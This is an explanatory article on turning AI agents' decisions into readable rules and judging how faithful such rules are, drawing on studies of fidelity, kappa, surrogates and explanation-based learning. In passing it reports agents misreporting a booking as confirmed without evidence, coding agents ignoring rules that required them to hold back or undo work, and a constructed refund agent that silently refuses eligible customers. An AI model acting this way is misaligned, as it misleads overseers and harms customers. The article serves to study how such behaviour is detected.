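# Turning the decisions of AI agents into readable rules, and how far the rules can be trusted

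## Agents, rules and three uses of a rule

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by choosing actions step by step, with little or no human involvement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Companies use these agents to answer customers, move money and change software, but nobody can tell just by inspecting the network why an agent chose one action over another.

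One response is to restate the agent's behaviour as explicit rules. A rule pairs a condition with the action or verdict that follows from it. People can read a set of rules, test it on cases and sometimes run it in place of the model. The idea is decades older than language models. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method for extracting rules from a feedforward network to 1988. Most of the methods it reviews assume a fixed list of inputs and a single output, usually a class. An agent, by contrast, reads free text and takes many steps, each depending on the results of the last.

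### How an agent runs

A language model by itself retains nothing between calls. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes the program that surrounds it, which keeps the current goal, recent observations and intermediate results in a working memory. On each cycle, the program builds a prompt (the text sent to the model) from this memory, calls the model, and parses the reply into an action. The action is often a call to a tool, a function such as a database lookup or a payment, which the program runs. The program then adds the result to working memory as text and starts the next cycle. Many agents also have a long-term memory for earlier episodes, facts and procedures.

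The simulated refund desk in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) is a convenient small example. It has seven tools, which fetch the customer's record, the order and the refund policy, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case and send a reply. The written procedure is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for that item, confirm eligibility before any money moves, and refund exactly the authorised amount. The software does not enforce any of this. If an agent skips the eligibility check and calls the refund tool anyway, the money goes out, as it would with a real payment service. The rule the desk actually follows therefore has to be found in the agent's choices, since the written procedure only describes what was intended.

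Each step at Mohammadi's desk consists of a thought (text that precedes the action), a tool call and an observation. The trace of a run is the record of all its steps, with the opening request and the final reply. The agent's policy is what it would do in each situation it could meet. Anyone who wants to know the policy can look in the traces or in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training set.

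### Why the weights and the logs are not a readable policy

In principle, a language model's weights fix how likely each possible reply is for any prompt, but the weights are hard to interpret. Sumers and colleagues contrast the discrete, legible rules of older AI systems with the uninterpretable parameters of a language model, and random sampling of the replies makes analysis harder still. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, attribute the difficulty to how these models are made, since developers specify how a model learns but training determines what it learns. They also point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs can carry out very different computations, and one may rely on a brittle shortcut.

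Researchers have tools that translate parts of a model's internal state into words or labelled features. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on a task that should be easy with a readable policy. An AI predictor saw a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. For both target models, the predictor did no better with the tools than with the transcript alone. The tool outputs almost always mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but lacked the link between them. For one tool, explicit statements that the concept caused the behaviour appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier experiments where researchers had planted a hidden behaviour in the model, so this result does not settle how useful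 they are in general. It does mean that an overseer cannot yet get a readable policy by applying them to a model's weights.

Traces are at least in plain language, but *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are often too long and complex to inspect, especially for readers without technical training. A bigger problem is that the thoughts in a trace look like reasons but cannot safely be copied into a rulebook. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that written reasoning can persuade a reader even when it does not reflect the process that produced the answer. Vineis and colleagues build their explanations from observable behaviour instead. Their method breaks the user's goal into requirements and marks, at each step, whether the agent acted as if a requirement were met and whether the trace holds evidence that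 it was. This would expose, for example, an agent that reports a booking as confirmed when no tool ever returned a confirmation, but it would not explain why the agent did so.

A log that keeps only results loses even more information. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks from regulated fields such as banking and insurance. They checked separately whether each run reached the right business result and whether it followed the required process, for instance by giving the customer a legally required notice. Of 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right result, but only 13.8% passed both checks. In the paper's opening example, two agents file the same dispute for a bank customer, but one never gives the required notice. A rule fitted to the filed disputes would not distinguish between the two agents.

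Even a full trace that gave the real reasons would explain only one decision. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that judge whether a text is harmful. In one example, a judge flags a question about building a weapon in the video game Minecraft because it asks for a weapon, despite the game context. A reader learns that the request outweighed the context in this case, but would need to see many decisions to understand the policy as a whole, including whether a game context ever outweighs such a request.

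### One decision in four notations

Take a shop that refunds purchases of under 100 euros if the customer asks within 30 days. As an if-then rule:

IF amount < 100 AND days ≤ 30 THEN approve, ELSE refuse.

A decision tree puts the tests in sequence. The first node tests the amount. If the amount is 100 euros or more, the branch ends in a refusal. Otherwise, the branch goes to a second node, which tests the date and leads to an approval or a refusal.

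An automaton consists of states and the moves between them. This one starts in the state "amount open" and moves to "date open" if the amount is under 100 euros. From there it moves to "approved" if no more than 30 days have passed. If either test fails, it moves to "refused". The notation is clumsy for such a small decision, but it is useful when a decision depends on earlier steps, for example when a payment is allowed only after a completed eligibility check, because the current state records what has already happened.

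As a program, the decision takes four lines:

```
def decide(amount, days):
    if amount < 100 and days <= 30:
        return "approve"
    return "refuse"
```

All four produce the same decision on every request, and each counts as a set of rules. Whoever writes one of them must also settle details that the English sentence left vague. A purchase of exactly 100 euros fails, a request on day 30 passes, and somebody has to decide whether to count the days from the order or from the delivery.

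Even a short set of rules can have gaps and conflicts. Sumers and colleagues reproduce four thermostat rules written in 1972 by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. The thermostat stops when the temperature is between 70 and 72 degrees. Below 70 it turns the furnace on if the furnace is off, and above 72 it turns the furnace off if the furnace is on. Below 32 it calls for repairs and switches on an electric heater. At exactly 72 degrees, none of the conditions holds. At 20 degrees with the furnace off, two of them hold, so the system also needs an order of priority. Much of the appeal of rules is that a reader can find problems like these in a minute.

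### Describing, advising and deciding

An extracted rule describes an agent's decisions but does not control them. Gajcin and colleagues, for example, condense a judge's many explained verdicts into a short list of rules of the form "harmful if this, despite that", and the judge goes on deciding as before. A wrong extracted rule does not change how any customer is treated, but it misleads the overseer (the operator, auditor, investigator or regulator who checks the agent), who may then approve the agent for behaviour it does not have. The rule must therefore match the agent, even where the agent's decisions are not sensible. El Mekkaoui and colleagues separate accuracy, which compares the rules' outputs with the right answers, from fidelity, which compares them with the network's outputs. Rules with high fidelity may still not be faithful, meaning that they may not name the factors that actually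 produce the decisions.

An advisory rule reaches the model as text, in its prompt or in a file that it loads, and the model may or may not act on it. Software developers write many such rules for coding agents, in files with names like AGENTS.md. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested agents on 86 programming tasks with one instruction added to these files, which was to put a certain comment at the top of every Python function they added or modified. Claude Opus 5 complied in 78.0% of sessions when the instruction was a direct order and in 64.2% when it began with "if". For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 71.6% and 35.6%, and two open-weight models stayed under 21% whatever the wording. The study tested only one sentence per style, so some of the gap may be due to the particular sentences. Still, every model for which wording made a significant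 difference complied less often with the "if" version than with the direct order. This is a problem for advisory rules, because a rule is naturally written as a condition followed by an action.

Advice also has to reach the model. According to *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents that received only a repository and a task opened the project's policy file in 3.5% of 347 runs. When shown the instruction, they would add a disclosure or run an extra check, but they did not follow rules that required them to hold back or undo their work. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,541 agent-written commits (saved code changes) from 268 repositories of real projects. Agents there followed instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others practically never.

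So a mistake in an advisory rule may do harm or do nothing, depending on whether the model takes the advice. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of skills, which are reusable procedures for agents. Curated skills raised the share of tasks solved by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents generated for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. It hardly matters whether advice matches the model's earlier behaviour, since advice is usually meant to change it. The rule should instead be compared with what a model does after reading it.

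A compiled rule runs in place of the model. The step from advice to compilation can be small. As Jiang and colleagues define a skill, its procedure may be natural-language instructions or executable code, so a shop could store its refund procedure either way. Trace compilers automate this step. For example, *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) turns successful runs into a workflow that calls a model only at marked points. A mistake in a compiled rule directly makes the program pay or refuse wrongly every time the condition recurs, with no model at that step to flag an odd case. The danger is greatest for actions that can't be undone, and *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a compiler that rejects a task when the traces don't fully determine such an action.

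A compiled rule should be judged by whether its actions are right, so where the model was wrong, the rule should correct the error rather than copy it. But often nobody has written down the right action, so the model's behaviour remains a partial guide. The compiler of García-Carrasco and colleagues, for example, never receives a description of the task, so everything it captures about the task comes from the traces, including the model's recurring mistakes.

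### A constructed refund agent

In this constructed example, a shop uses a refund agent with tools much like those at Mohammadi's desk and has records of 10,000 of its decisions. Under the shop's terms, a customer is eligible for a refund if the purchase cost less than 100 euros and the request comes within 30 days. An analyst goes through the records and writes down a readable rule that approves a refund if both conditions are met. The agent's decisions match this rule except in 50 cases, where it refuses eligible customers who mention a lawyer in their messages.

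Nobody at the shop asked for the exception. Real models also react to stray phrases. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that turned what should have been a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. They traced the change to the words "I'm hooked on being accepted" by rewording the prompt and sampling new answers. With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. The shop analyst's rule doesn't include the wording of a message, so rereading it won't reveal the effect of mentioning lawyers.

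As a description of the agent, the rule is wrong about the fifty people who would matter most to an investigator. If the shop pastes the rule into the agent's prompt, the refusals may or may not stop. If the shop runs the rule as a program in place of the agent, all fifty get their money, and here the rule's disagreement with the agent is an advantage. The text of the rule is the same in all three cases, and it would be the same for an agent without this exception. What would an overseer need to know before relying on such a rule?

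## What it means for a rule to be faithful

The shop analyst's refund rule matches the agent on 99.5% of the recorded decisions, all except the fifty refusals of customers who mentioned a lawyer. There are several ways to measure how good a rule is, and this one scores better on some than on others.

### Accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four criteria for rules taken from a neural network: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives their usual definitions. Accuracy and fidelity are each measured as a share of test cases. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training sessions classify cases the same way. Comprehensibility is usually measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each. El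 Mekkaoui and colleagues also list completeness, the share of cases that the rules cover.

The number of conditions in a rule is a crude measure of how easy it is to understand. The rule "IF the customer seems dishonest THEN refuse" has only one condition, but two readers could apply it in opposite ways.

In symbols, let R(x) be the output of the rules on a case x, A(x) the output of the agent and h(x) the right answer. For cases x drawn from a distribution D:

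fidelity = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ A(x))

accuracy = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ h(x))

Zhou points out that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. Where the agent is wrong, a rule can copy the agent or give the right answer, but it can't do both. Suppose the refund agent's only mistakes are the fifty refusals. The analyst's rule then has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 99.5%. If the analyst adds an exception for customers who mention a lawyer, fidelity rises to 100% and accuracy falls to 99.5%. Zhou proposes ignoring fidelity when the aim is a readable system that decides well, and ignoring accuracy when the aim is to understand the network. So a compiled rule is best judged by its accuracy, and an extracted rule by its fidelity.

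### Fidelity on which cases?

Fidelity can't be calculated until someone chooses the distribution D. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) shows that the overall disagreement is an average of the disagreements in each region of the input space, weighted by how many cases fall there. The refund rule differs from the agent only when an eligible customer mentions a lawyer, which happens in 0.5% of cases, so its fidelity is 99.5%. If an investigator instead drew the test cases from complaints, and half of them came from such customers, the same rule's fidelity would be 50%.

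Burger demonstrates the effect with a small neural network that separates two classes of points on a plane. Burger chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided and fitted a surrogate around each one, a simple readable model meant to reproduce the network's outputs nearby. Burger trained each surrogate on 3,000 random points around its target and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's was 0.0536 over all test points, but 0.1094 over those closest to the target the surrogate was supposed to explain.

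Artificial test cases may also describe situations that cannot occur. In a second experiment, Burger added random noise to census records, and about 73% of the resulting records broke physical constraints, for instance by having a negative capital gain. Keeping the correlations between the columns did not help. An analyst who tests an agent on invented requests could easily be measuring fidelity on impossible customers.

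### Kappa and agreement per class

A rule can easily reach high fidelity when the agent nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose that only 100 of the shop's 10,000 requests are ineligible. The agent refuses those 100 and the fifty from customers who mentioned a lawyer, so a rule that approves every request matches the agent 98.5% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side approves and refuses, then

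kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The rule that approves everybody gets 0. The analyst's rule gets 0.80, which suggests that it is missing something. Agreement per class is more informative, because it shows that the analyst's rule reproduces all of the agent's approvals but only two thirds of its refusals.

Both remedies depend on the mix of cases, as a second version of the shop shows. It has 2,000 ineligible requests, but the agent, the rule and the fifty refusals are the same as in the first.

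| Ineligible requests | Fidelity | Kappa | Agent's refusals that the rule reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 0.80 | 100 of 150 (66.7%) |
| 2,000 | 99.5% | 0.98 | 2,000 of 2,050 (97.6%) |

Kappa can shift much more than this, even when the number of agreements stays the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. With 52 shared "yes" ratings and one shared "no", kappa was 0.18. When the paper changed the split to 27 shared "yes" ratings and 26 shared "no" ratings, kappa rose to 0.77. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* therefore encourages researchers to report kappa together with the prevalence, the agreement on positive and negative cases, and the frequency of every combination of answers.

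Even the full table would not show the references to lawyers, because it sorts cases by the decision and not by what the customer wrote. If the records contain the disagreements, the simplest remedy is to read them. All fifty messages mention a lawyer, and a person could read them in an afternoon.

### What a clean test leaves open

If a smaller sample contains no disagreements, the analyst can still put an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. If that rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all agree is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. A test of 1,000 cases with no disagreements still allows a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 disagreements in a year with a million requests. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the analyst needs about 30,000 cases with no disagreements.

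Drug regulators use the same calculation for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age group, where the bound is much weaker. A random sample of 1,000 refund requests would contain about five eligible customers who mention a lawyer. The constructed agent refuses all such customers, so even one in the sample would expose it. An agent that refused a third of them would pass a test on five about one time in eight. With no disagreements in five cases, the exact 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is 45%.

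The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the agent will handle. The steps of one run share a customer, a prompt and a history, so 1,000 decisions from forty runs are weaker evidence than 1,000 decisions from separate runs. If the supplier updates the model, the analyst has to start again.

### Right output, wrong reason

All the measures so far compare outputs, whereas faithfulness concerns how the agent reaches them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether an interpretation was right would already understand the model. A shop manager who finds the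 refund rule sensible has compared it with the shop's terms rather than with the agent's reasoning, and the analyst's idea of a sensible rule probably came from those terms too.

A rule can have perfect fidelity on a sample and still name the wrong factor. Suppose that the shop sends every order of 100 euros or more by courier and everything cheaper by ordinary post, and that a sample of 1,000 decisions happens to include no customer who mentions a lawyer. On this sample, the following rule agrees with the agent every time:

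IF sent by post AND days ≤ 30 THEN approve, ELSE refuse.

The rule uses the delivery method, which the agent never looks at. More records of the same kind would not reveal this mistake, because price and delivery method always change together in them. The analyst has to separate the two, for example by giving the agent a copy of an 80-euro order marked as sent by courier, which the agent approves and the rule refuses. Without such a test, the rule would fail once the shop started sending cheap orders by courier.

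*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a more serious example. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In the data Rudin has worked with, race is correlated with both. A surrogate could therefore imitate such a model well with a rule that predicts arrest because the person is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but the fit alone could not establish this.

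Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, describe the same gap as the difference between external fidelity, which is agreement on predictions, and internal fidelity, which is agreement on how the models decide. One way to estimate internal fidelity is to rank the inputs by their importance to each model and correlate the rankings. The delivery rule would score badly because it relies on delivery method, which has no effect on the agent's decisions.

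According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people who use fidelity to test faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is useful in one direction, because if the rule and the agent decide differently, the rule has missed something. But matching decisions do not in general imply matching reasoning, as the delivery rule shows for any set of records in which price and delivery method go together. An unfaithful rule can therefore have high fidelity, however many records of that kind the analyst collects.

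### Two studies that grade agreement by level

Two studies from 2026 measured how far agreement on outputs extends to agreement on reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examined whether researchers can explain a closed language model by studying an open one, whose internals they can inspect. It compared eleven models at three levels. At the observational level, it tested whether two models give similar answers with similar confidence. At the causal level, it tested whether removing the same piece of the prompt shifts both models' answers in the same way; the size of such a shift is called an attribution. At the structural level, it compared the internals of the open models.

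On 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, one model's predictions explained 71.8% of the variation in another's for the median pair of models. For attributions measured by removing one sentence at a time, the figure was 45.1%. Removing single words instead lowered it to 16.8%, although agreement on predictions hardly changed. Noise does not explain the gap at the sentence level, since repeated measurements put the highest attainable figure at 91.3% or more.

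The structural results show that internal evidence can mislead too, because two models can have similar attention patterns and still depend on different sentences. Attention patterns record how strongly a model weighs each part of its input. They were very similar across the open models, with a median similarity of 90.4%, but explained only about 0.2% of the variation in attributions.

Some of the agreement on predictions arose because both models often knew the answer. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", median agreement was 49.8% for predictions and 42.8% for attributions. Among those whose answer was "false", it was slightly higher for attributions. Among questions that both models got right, attributions agreed far more than predictions did. So reasons don't always agree less than outputs, but when the right answer is obvious, high agreement on outputs is weak evidence that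 the reasons agree. The same is true of an agent and a rule that both mostly follow the shop's terms. The study's percentages don't indicate how an extracted rule would score, because the study compared language models with each other and not with rules, and because removing a sentence can leave an odd prompt.

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set a stricter standard for rules. The models in their study receive a table in which some rows have labels, and predict the labels of the others without any further training. For each model, the researchers proposed a simple rule for how it gets from its internal state to a prediction. They called a rule a faithful surrogate if it passed four tests:

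- its probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's, averaged over 49 datasets;
- its accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the model's;
- its predicted labels agreed with the model's at a kappa of at least 0.8;
- it survived an intervention that kept only the components named in the rule.

The rule for the model TabPFNv2 is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the attention each row gets at one late layer. It passed on 40 of the 49 datasets. When the researchers made the attention at that layer uniform, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, the same as always guessing the most common label. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the internal representations of the rows in each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average. It passed on 43 datasets. A third model, Mitra, also seemed to use a weighted vote, but despite a correlation of 0.89, the rule failed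 because it was 4.5 points less accurate than the model.

TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 are almost equally accurate, at 85.4% and 86.4%, so their scores don't show that they work differently. Swapping their rules does show it, because TabICLv2's class-average rule lost 33 points on TabPFNv2, and TabPFNv2's voting rule lost 40 on TabICLv2. The rules also helped find weaknesses. If TabPFNv2 predicts by voting, flipping the labels of the rows that get the most attention should mislead it, and it did.

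The intervention improves on fidelity alone, but its result is narrower than the word "faithful" suggests. The uniform-attention test shows that TabPFNv2 needs the attention at that layer, but other components may contribute, especially when there are many classes. Biloš and colleagues present the rules as testable descriptions of behaviour, not as claims about the internal computation. A shop manager also could not use the rules, because someone must first extract thousands of internal numbers from the network before the vote can start.

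Jacovi and Goldberg had called for grades of this kind in 2020. They expected that researchers could always find some input on which an interpretation fails, so they proposed judging how faithful it is for a given task or region of inputs. For the refund agent, an accurate grade might be that the rule lists the right factors for customers who don't mention a lawyer.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

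Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the whole approach for high-stakes decisions. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model any more. Any explanation of a true black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. Since people can't rely on an explanation that may be wrong in the case before them, Rudin concludes that they should use models they can read in the first place.

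**A perfect explanation would equal the model in its outputs, but it could be much easier to read.** Suppose the shop trains a neural network with a million weights on amounts and dates, and the network ends up computing exactly the refund rule. The four-line program gives the same output as the network on every input, and a person can read it in ten seconds. Rudin allows for this case in a parenthesis, by counting the original model as interpretable. But "interpretable" seems the wrong word for a million weights, and nobody could have known that it applied until somebody found the program and checked that the two were equivalent.

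Rudin's practical point still holds despite the objection, because a shop that has the program has no reason to keep running the network. But if the shop does keep the network, an outside auditor still needs the program as a description of it. Such a perfect translation is realistic only for narrow decisions with a few well-defined inputs. An agent that reads whatever customers write is unlikely to have an equivalent short program.

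**An imperfect explanation can be useful if its users know where it is wrong.** Every imperfect explanation is wrong somewhere, as Jacovi and Goldberg agree, and Rudin argues that users therefore can't trust one. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users don't know which tenth. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that scientists learn from idealised models all the time, and that users can learn from an explanation if they know where it departs from the truth. For example, an analyst who has read the fifty disagreements can use the refund rule safely for everybody else. But a fidelity score doesn't show where the errors are, and in practice a score is often all that an overseer gets.

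Disagreements over outputs are also easier to detect, because anyone who can run both the rule and the agent on a case will see them. The recidivism rule that names race is more dangerous because it gives the same prediction as the model, so a judge who compared the two outputs would find nothing wrong.

Some critics go further than Rudin and argue that any match between an explanation and the model's reasoning is a matter of chance, as *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarizes their case. This is too strong for a rule that has passed intervention tests like those of Biloš and colleagues. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues more moderately that a faithful description of a reliable model gives a weak form of understanding, which is knowledge of what the model uses and how that is associated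 with its outputs, perhaps only probabilistically. An overseer could use this knowledge to decide which cases to look at, but it would not be enough to tell a customer why the agent refused a particular request.

High-stakes decisions should use readable models. Those models must also be accurate enough, and Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. The best-known evidence is a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The COMPAS risk score uses over 130 factors and has similar error rates on the same data. In a project on failures in New York's power grid, Rudin found differences of at most 1% between algorithms on a fixed dataset.

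These are good examples, but both involve data that people had already organised into meaningful columns, the kind of data for which Rudin makes the claim most firmly. They provide little evidence about tasks such as reading an angry email. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) adds that nobody can retrofit a readable design to an existing system, so its overseer has to work with explanations made afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that claims that a method is "inherently interpretable" need testing. Researchers had made this claim about attention mechanisms before later work cast doubt on whether attention reflects a model's reasons.

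Rudin's proposed regulation is more cautious than the paper's title. It would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. At the refund shop, eligibility depends on two numbers, so the stricter version would require the four-line program for that step and leave the language model to read messages and write replies. But if the model also has to work out the delivery date from a customer's message, it can still cause a wrongful refusal by getting the date wrong.

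## Learning rules by explaining a solved case

A rule such as "approve refunds for posted orders" can fit a thousand records and still use the wrong factor, because the records contain the agent's decisions but not its reasons. In the 1980s, AI researchers developed a way to learn a rule from one solved case. The learner works out why the solution works and keeps only the facts needed to explain it.

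Ellman (1987), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, illustrates the idea with the card game hearts, in which players try not to win tricks that contain hearts. A student watches a teacher who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts. Another player has led the eight of hearts, so the teacher must play a heart, and chooses the seven. The student reasons that the teacher should lose this trick because the winner will collect penalty points. High cards are a liability in later tricks, so the teacher should also play the highest heart that is sure to lose, which is the seven. Because this reasoning doesn't use the score, the number of the trick or the teacher's other suits, the student can form a general rule that whenever a trick contains hearts, a player should play the highest legal card that is sure to lose. In another trick, where the first player led a spade, the same rule gives the eight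 of spades.

Some of this research started from the observation that people often seem to learn a general rule from a single case. Ellman remarks that the literature cites no experiment showing that they do.

### The cup example

*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) turned the idea into a general procedure with four inputs. One of its examples, adapted from an earlier program by Winston and colleagues, is learning to recognise a cup.

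- The goal concept defines what the learner should recognise. Here, a cup is anything that is liftable, stable and an open vessel.
- The training example is one particular cup. It belongs to Edgar, has a certain colour, is light, and has a handle, a flat bottom and a concavity that points upward.
- The domain theory is the knowledge that links the features of the example to the goal concept.
- The operationality criterion says in what terms the learned rule must be written. This rule is for a vision system, so it may mention only structural features such as handles and flat bottoms.

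Without the last input there would be nothing to learn, since the definition of a cup is already correct. The trouble is that a camera can't see whether something is liftable. The domain theory fills the gap with three rules:

```
IF x is light AND x has a handle            THEN x is liftable
IF x has a bottom AND the bottom is flat    THEN x is stable
IF x has a concavity AND it points upward   THEN x is an open vessel
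```

The learner first explains the example by proving that Edgar's cup fits the definition. The cup is liftable because it is light and has a handle, stable because it has a flat bottom, and an open vessel because its concavity points upward. Every branch of the proof must end in a feature that the operationality criterion allows. The proof doesn't use the cup's owner or colour, so the learner drops them.

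It then generalizes by working backwards from the goal concept, this time for any object x. For x to be a cup, it must be liftable, stable and an open vessel. For x to be liftable by the first rule, it must be light and have some part that is a handle. Doing the same for the other two properties gives the new rule:

```
IF   x is light
AND  x has a handle
AND  x has a bottom that is flat
AND  x has a concavity that points upward
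THEN x is a cup
```

Here the learner could have got the same result by replacing Edgar's cup with x throughout the proof. Some early programs did this, but Mitchell and colleagues show with a second example that it doesn't always work. A box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 stands safely on an end table. According to the domain theory, an object is safe to stack on another if it is lighter, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 unless there is other information. If the learner replaces only the names of the objects, the rule covers only boxes with this exact volume and density. If it also lets volume and density take any value, the rule allows an anvil to be stacked on the table. Working backwards through the proof gives the right condition, which is that volume times density must be less than 5.

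The description of the box does not include this condition. A learner that only compares examples would have to find it among a huge number of possible relations, most of them irrelevant. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an irrelevant relation in which the owners of the two objects are of different sexes.

The same procedure can learn when to take an action, which is closer to what an agent has to learn. In another example from the paper, a program has solved the integral of 7x² by moving the 7 outside the integral and then applying the standard formula for powers of x. The goal concept is "problems in which moving the constant outside is useful", and the explanation is that these two steps led to an expression with no integral left. The formula fails when the exponent is −1, so working backwards through both steps gives a rule that recommends moving the constant outside for any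 constant and any exponent except −1. The program learns this exception without first having to fail on a problem with that exponent.

### Why one example is enough

The cup rule follows logically from the definition and the domain theory, so Edgar's cup is not evidence for it, and a second cup would not make it more certain. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the method could in principle work without examples. But a program that derived every possible rule for recognising cups would in effect be designing every possible kind of cup, and would waste most of its effort on cups nobody will ever make. The example directs the learner to a rule that is likely to be useful.

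A rule learned by explaining one example covers only the cases that fit the explanation. Mitchell and colleagues mention a styrofoam cup that people can grasp because it is conical. The rule learned from Edgar's cup requires a handle, so it doesn't apply to this one. To cover it, the learner would need another example and a theory that explains why a cone is easy to grasp. A rule learned in this way gives a sufficient condition, so an object that fails it may still be a cup.

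Everything such a learner concludes was already implicit in what it knew, so one could object that it never learns anything new. Mitchell and colleagues concede the point but call it somewhat misleading. The rules of chess logically determine the best way to play, but someone who has just read them still has to learn nearly everything about playing well.

### The guarantee depends on the domain theory

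The learned rule is only as reliable as the premises of its proof. A light plastic bucket with a handle and a flat bottom counts as a cup, because the definition of a cup requires only a liftable, stable, open vessel. A light mug glued to a shelf counts as liftable because of an error in the domain theory. No step of the procedure would catch either mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect a theory that can support proofs for most real tasks. No economic theory can prove why a certain share price doubled in a year. At best, it can suggest that the company's cash reserves may matter and that the president's middle initial probably doesn't. The theory of chess is complete, but nobody could use it to prove that an opening move is good, because the proof would be too long. A theory can also contradict itself. If someone measures the volume and density of an end table,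 the theory in the stacking example may give it two different weights.

Winston's original cup program used a weaker kind of theory. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it had no general rules and drew analogies with stored objects, such as a brick whose flat bottom made it stable and a suitcase whose handle made it liftable. The analogies provided a plausible explanation of why the example was a cup, but no proof. The program generalized anyway, on the unstated assumption that whatever made the brick stable would make any object stable.

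At the constructed refund shop, an analyst could use the shop's terms as the domain theory. Given one approved refund, for an 80-euro purchase after 12 days, the learner would prove that the customer was eligible and derive the rule about 100 euros and 30 days. But it would derive the same rule for any agent that approved this request, including the one that refuses customers who mention a lawyer. The explanation shows why the decision was right under the shop's terms, which may not be why the agent made it. Given one of the fifty refusals, the learner would find no proof that the customer should be refused, which would at least show that the refusal depended on something other than the terms.

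To describe the agent itself, the learner needs the premises and steps the agent actually used. An agent that reasons with explicit rules can supply them.

### Chunking in Soar

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed framework meant to support every kind of intelligent behaviour. The rules it learns are called chunks, a term from psychology, where chunks help to explain why chess masters remember positions better than novices do. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) set out to test whether one simple mechanism, which only summarizes the system's own problem solving, could be enough for every kind of learning.

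Soar keeps its long-term knowledge as if-then rules and the current situation in a working memory. On each cycle, Soar fires every rule whose conditions hold, and some of these rules add preferences, for example that one action is better than another. When no more rules can fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to choose what to do next. If the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse. This can happen because no preference compares two candidate actions, each is marked as better than the other, the rules have rejected every candidate, or no rule suggests anything.

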